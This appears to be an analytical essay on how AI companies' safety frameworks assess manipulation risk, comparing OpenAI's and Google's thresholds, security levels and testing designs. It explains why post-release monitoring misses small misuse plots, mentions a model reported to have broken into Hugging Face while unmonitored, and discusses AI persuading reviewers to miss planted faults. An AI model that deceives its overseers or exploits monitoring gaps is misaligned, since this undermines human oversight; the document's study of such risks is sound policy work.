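Assessing manipulation as an enabler of other catastrophes, rather than separately, most clearly changes how severe it is judged to be. On its own, fraud would have to take $10,000 each from 20 million people to cost $200 billion, and deaths and dollars don't measure the loss of a country's ability to govern itself. But if a lie gets an attacker past an alarm at a chemical plant, all the resulting deaths count toward its severity.

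Whether the harm can be undone also depends on what the manipulation leads to. An election decided by manipulation can be rerun, or its result reversed at the next election, unless the winner abolishes elections. Nobody can reverse a release of toxic gas, even if the technician realises an hour later that the inspector was a fraud.

Assessing manipulation as part of the catastrophe it could enable improves measurement, but only for some requests. Tests of whether an AI changes people's opinions do not closely track the loss of self-government, and they did not predict which AI would get more people to sign petitions. But a company could test whether employees at a cooperating firm give a password to someone posing as a technician, which is close to what an attacker needs. Nobody could ethically test whether a chemist can be recruited to commit murder.

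The requirement that the harm be new is harder to meet when manipulation enables another harm, because a skilled con artist could have telephoned the chemical plant in 2021. But AI could now let a plotter who lies badly or doesn't speak the technician's language make a convincing call. OpenAI accepts this kind of reasoning for weapons. Its "high" biological threshold concerns known threats, and the danger is new because novices could create them.

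However, meeting the criteria as an enabler does not by itself justify a separate category. Translation software and online maps could also help a poison gas attack, and would inherit the attack's severity in the same way. A sensible company would therefore also ask whether manipulation is the limiting step. Manipulation is most likely to be the limiting step when a lie makes a dangerous request look routine, and unlikely to be in a biological plot that would probably fail in the laboratory anyway.

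On this reading, OpenAI's definition of severe harm gave it a reasonable case for dropping persuasion as a standalone danger. Its case for leaving out social engineering by human criminals was weaker, because such manipulation can meet most of the criteria and OpenAI had previously counted it.

### Google's exploratory threshold

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025, and kept it in the next version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

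The definition depends on both a model's ability to manipulate people and the consequences of that manipulation. An experiment can show that a model changes what people believe and do, but to show that severe harm would result, Google also needs to describe a pathway to that harm in the given context and estimate the other steps. A highly manipulative model could therefore stay below the threshold because nobody had worked out what its manipulation might lead to.

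Google recommends moderate security for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so the framework links each threshold to a level of protection against theft. The level for manipulation is "2+", which is meant to stop dishonest employees and well-resourced criminal groups through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google argues that stricter security would not justify the harm to innovation, because harm from manipulation tends to develop more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

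Both reasons apply better to mass propaganda than to manipulation of one person. Fact-checkers and rival messages have time to counter a campaign that lasts months, but not to help a commander who has to decide in ten minutes. Even so, these objections may not justify stricter security. Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its first thresholds on weapons and hacking, and a criminal who wants a convincing script may not need to steal the best model, since openly available ones write well.

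Google reserves the term "cross-cutting risk factor" for the ability to do AI research. A model that speeds up AI development could make every other danger grow faster, and society might be less able to manage the result. Google recommends stronger security for such models, at levels 3 and 4. Persuasion fits the term less well because it helps only with steps that depend on people, while better AI research could improve every capability, including persuasion. But many steps depend on people, including decisions by those who supervise AI, and Google's framework has no rule for passing its findings on manipulation to the teams that assess weapons or hacking.

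The 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons and one for models that can evade oversight. It set none for manipulation, though it may add more levels. A lower level might suit manipulation particularly well, because many of its plausible harms, such as large frauds, fall short of catastrophe.

In 2025 Mowshowitz regretted that other leading companies' frameworks had never included persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time acknowledged the possible risks of highly persuasive models but did not cover them, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough.

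### What monitoring after release can catch

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is a better defence against many kinds of manipulation, particularly influence operations, than testing it beforehand. There is a good case for this, because the effect of propaganda depends on who sees it and how often, which laboratory tests can't reproduce. After release, a company can see how people use its product and close the accounts of those who misuse it.

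Monitoring works much better against large operations than small ones. If each harmful conversation had a 1% chance of alerting the company, independently of the others, a campaign that needs 1,000 conversations would escape notice about once in 23,000 attempts. A plot that needs five would escape 95% of the time. If the chance of an alert rose to 20%, the small plot would still escape about a third of the time. Its conversations might also look harmless, because a request to draft a polite email from a safety inspector resembles ordinary office work.

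A company can monitor only the models it runs. Anyone can download an openly available model, such as the small one that researchers trained to persuade in 2025, and use it without being monitored.

Monitoring also depends on companies judging correctly where to look. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. That case involved hacking, but a company that never tests persuasion could underestimate a model's ability to persuade in the same way. Testing before release would at least help it decide which uses to watch most closely.

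### Three ways to organise the tests

A company that decides to test for manipulation could give it a separate category, add a test to each existing domain, or have one team measure persuasion and share the result for use in every domain.

| Design | What a test would measure | What it would miss | What it might count twice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | Change in people's beliefs and actions, compared with human persuaders | Help with plots that belong to other domains | Plots that the weapons team also counts | Thousands of volunteers for each major model |
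| Test in each domain | Success at a request typical of that domain | Harms outside every domain, and the total across domains | Little, if each attack is listed once | A new test for every domain |
| Shared measurement | How much AI multiplies success on a few standard requests | Unusual requests, and standalone harm | The same increase, if every team reports it as its own | A risk model in each domain that can use the result |

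Suppose a new model shifts political opinion by 13 points, up from 12 for the previous model, but the share of employees who give their password to a fake technician rises from 5% to 10%. A separate manipulation category based on opinion experiments would show almost no change. A cybersecurity team with its own test would notice, but the biological team might never hear about it, even though a laboratory worker's password could help someone steal a pathogen. If the teams shared a measurement, both would get the result.

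A separate category for manipulation makes somebody responsible for the subject, and the company has to explain itself publicly if it drops the category, as OpenAI did. It can also cover harms that don't fit elsewhere. OpenAI's three tracked categories have no obvious place for vaccine refusal, a coup or a forged message in a military crisis, so tests within those categories would miss several of the pathways that manipulation might enable.

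Opinion experiments are cheap by the standards of AI companies. The debating contest paid about £12 an hour for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would cost roughly £28,000 in wages. Time is a greater obstacle for a company that releases models often, and the tests would still measure the wrong thing for most plots.

Tests within each domain come closest to what an attacker would ask for. For hacking, a company could run simulated fraud against a firm's staff with the firm's consent. For laboratories, it could test whether workers release a harmless sample to a caller using a false identity. For AI oversight, it could give reviewers outputs with planted faults and measure how many more they miss after reading the model's justifications. These tests would be expensive to repeat, and a cautious laboratory might refuse to take part. Each team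 would also see only its share of the danger, so the teams might not notice that a safeguard against deception would help all of them.

A shared measurement would avoid that, but one number would not be enough, because Google DeepMind found that a model's success at manipulation on one subject did not predict its success on another. The team would need separate results for at least a routine request to one person, a small request to many people and an attempt to mislead a reviewer. It would have to report that it has no reliable measurement for recruitment to a serious crime, rather than use one from opinion experiments.

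A shared measurement also needs a rule that makes people act on it. OpenAI already has a partial precedent. If it finds long-range autonomy in a model that has reached the high threshold in any tracked category, it plans to require a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own. A similar rule for persuasion could require developers to redo their risk estimates in every domain when a model's chance of success on a standard request rises by half. Developers would not hold back a model for its persuasiveness alone, but they would have to redo their chemical weapons estimate if a model became much better at deceiving suppliers.

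This combination of a shared measurement and a rule for reopening other assessments seems the best of the three designs for assessing manipulation as an enabler, with additional tests inside a domain where a lie is most likely to be the limiting step. A company that also worries about people gradually losing their independent judgement would still need a separate category, because no other team would be looking for that loss. Either way, the shared result is useful only to teams that have estimated the other steps.
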